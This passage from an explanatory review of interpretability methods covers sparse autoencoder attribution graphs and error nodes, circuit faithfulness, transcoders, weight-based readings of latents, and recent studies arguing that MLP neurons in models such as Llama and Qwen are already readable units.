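1. Choose a measure m of the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.
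2. Run the model on two texts that differ in the relevant respect, such as a singular and a plural subject.
3. Estimate how much m would change if each latent took its value from the second text.
4. Keep the nodes with large effects and estimate the effects between them in the same way.

Testing every latent separately would take too long, so step 3 uses a gradient. Let x again be the activation and hⱼ the value of latent j, with x′ and hⱼ′ for the second text. If g is the gradient of m with respect to x, the estimated effects are

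latent j: (hⱼ′ − hⱼ)(g · dⱼ)

error term e: g · (e′ − e)

The error term gets its own node because the latents alone don't fully reconstruct the activation. The estimated effects of the latents and the error node always add up to g · (x′ − x), whatever the dictionary. Even random latents would give a graph that accounts for the whole estimated change, because the error node makes up the difference, so a complete total is no evidence that the latents follow the model's computation. The graph supports that claim only if a few latents account for most of the change and the error node for little, and Karvonen notes that the error node is often among the most important nodes.

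Researchers then test the circuit by disabling everything outside it, usually by substituting average values, and computing

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with everything disabled) / (m for the full model − m with everything disabled)

If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the disabled model 0.5, faithfulness is 0.8. Error nodes can inflate this score too. If an SAE's latents never fire, its error term holds everything that varies in the activation, so a circuit of error nodes alone would be perfectly faithful without explaining anything. The score is much more informative when researchers report it both with and without the error nodes.

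Tracing the error node further back doesn't help much. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the earlier residual stream and the blocks that feed into that layer, but could explain only about 10% of it.

Circuits can still be useful when they are incomplete. Marks and colleagues improved a classifier's performance on new data by removing latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. For this to work, the latents must separate relevant cues from irrelevant ones, but they don't have to match every variable in the model. Finding such variables is the harder task in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where SAE latents did no better than plain coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that transformed activations non-linearly substantially improved results in a later competition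 on the benchmark. Some variables may therefore not be single directions, although a flexible transformation could also construct a variable that the model doesn't use.

### Transcoders imitate a computation

Circuits are hard to trace with residual-stream SAEs because an MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. Each MLP neuron combines many latents non-linearly, so the effect of one latent on another depends on which other latents are active.

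A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider, sparser one. It receives the MLP's input u and learns to produce the MLP's output, with the loss

‖T(u) − MLP(u)‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

where T(u) is the transcoder's output. An earlier transcoder's latent i adds hᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and a later transcoder's latent j reads the stream along its encoder direction eⱼ. Ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of i to j is

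hᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

If hᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Only hᵢ depends on the text, so the dot product describes a connection that holds for every input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced this use of transcoders. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, its transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same approach to models of biological cells.

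A transcoder imitates a block's output, which is closer to the second claim than reconstructing an activation, but it can still reach the right output by different steps than the model's. In the sparse five-layer model described earlier, whose neurons served as known units, transcoders matched those units better than SAEs did. At a larger scale, Karvonen cites Anthropic's replacement models, which substitute transcoders for all the MLPs and matched the original model's output only about half the time, even on fairly simple behaviours. Transcoders also leave attention unexplained.

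### Reading a latent's role from the weights

The model's own weights offer another way to find out what later layers do with a latent. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply each latent's directions by the matrices that read or write the stream:

- The encoder direction and the token vectors show which input tokens should activate the latent.
- The decoder direction and the unembedding matrix show which output tokens it should promote.
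- The decoder direction and the next layer's query and key matrices show how it should affect attention. A query determines what a position looks for, and a key determines which queries it attracts.

A latent counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, about 26% of latents met this test for output tokens, with the lowest rates in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share that met it for output tokens rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last. The share for input tokens started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Around layer 11, both shares were below 1%. Token lists therefore describe few latents at the depths where many SAEs are trained.

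Liu and Deng tested the predictions by removing semantic latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B at the passages where those latents fired most strongly. This typically changed the logit of the associated token by 0.8 to 7.1, while removing other latents of matched size changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The predictions also held for latents flagged for a role in attention. Removing latents predicted to direct a query typically changed the relevant head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched latent, and for keys the ratio was 9 to 37.

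These are good tests of the weight calculation on models of the right size. They are weaker evidence that the latents are the model's units, because Liu and Deng selected latents whose directions aligned strongly with the weights being tested. A random direction selected in the same way should also have a large effect. Their analysis covers only the direct path to the output and the next layer's attention, and omits the MLPs in between.

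### The case for neurons

If the aim is to find the units of the model's computation, the MLPs already have some. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron has the value

n = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the normalised stream, g and u are directions the neuron reads, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The neuron then adds n times a fixed output vector w to the stream. Nobody doubts that the model computes with neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed unreadable, and several studies from 2026 dispute that. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and use them to trace circuits with gradients.

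Cammarata makes the broadest version of the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that grow from one meaning into related ones, not to superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Since a neuron's value can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says these shares depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

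Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neuron descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

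The 95% comes from comparisons with random text, which earlier sections showed to be an easy test. The sparsity figure also leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

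The reply also tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest OLMo model tested (7B) needed about 105,000, and an 8B Granite model needed about 170,000. These are a lot of units for a full account of one token, though circuits for a single behaviour can be much smaller. The reply doesn't test the 90% claim, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a labelling study.

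The closest evidence for 7–13B models comes from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron in this model fire and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in layer 28 promotes "John" on seemingly unrelated inputs, where the answer is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer, but an existing description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

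In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on a particular occasion, so it doesn't contradict older findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues more generally that a unit can meet one criterion for having a single meaning and fail another.

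Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests on open models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. Anyone proposing an SAE for detection or steering should compare it with neurons, which need no dictionary training.

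### What this means for the residual stream

The residual stream has no neurons of its own. Its coordinates only hold sums, and no non-linear function acts on them one at a time, so readable neurons don't make the stream's coordinates readable. They do provide an exact way to write the stream, however. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so after layer 16 the activation is

token vector + 16 attention outputs + Σ n w over 229,376 neurons

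This sum has no error term, and every neuron in it is part of the model. But it has far more active terms than an SAE with an L0 of 50 or 100, and it doesn't break down the attention outputs.

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, the stream would still have superposition. The model's 458,752 neurons all write to the same 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. The recent work is a more direct challenge to SAEs trained on MLP activations than to those trained on the stream, where a compact summary of everything written so far is still useful.

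Neurons could help check such a summary. The encoder's dot product with the activation, split by block in an earlier section, can also be split by neuron, with each contributing n(eⱼ · w). A researcher could switch off the neurons that contribute most to a latent and see whether it stops firing. Later neurons whose g or u directions align with dⱼ may read the latent, in which case changing it should change their values. If one consistent group of neurons writes a latent and another reads it, that would be much stronger evidence that the latent is one of the model's variables than an effect on the output alone. The check would also have to include attention heads when they move the relevant information between tokens.
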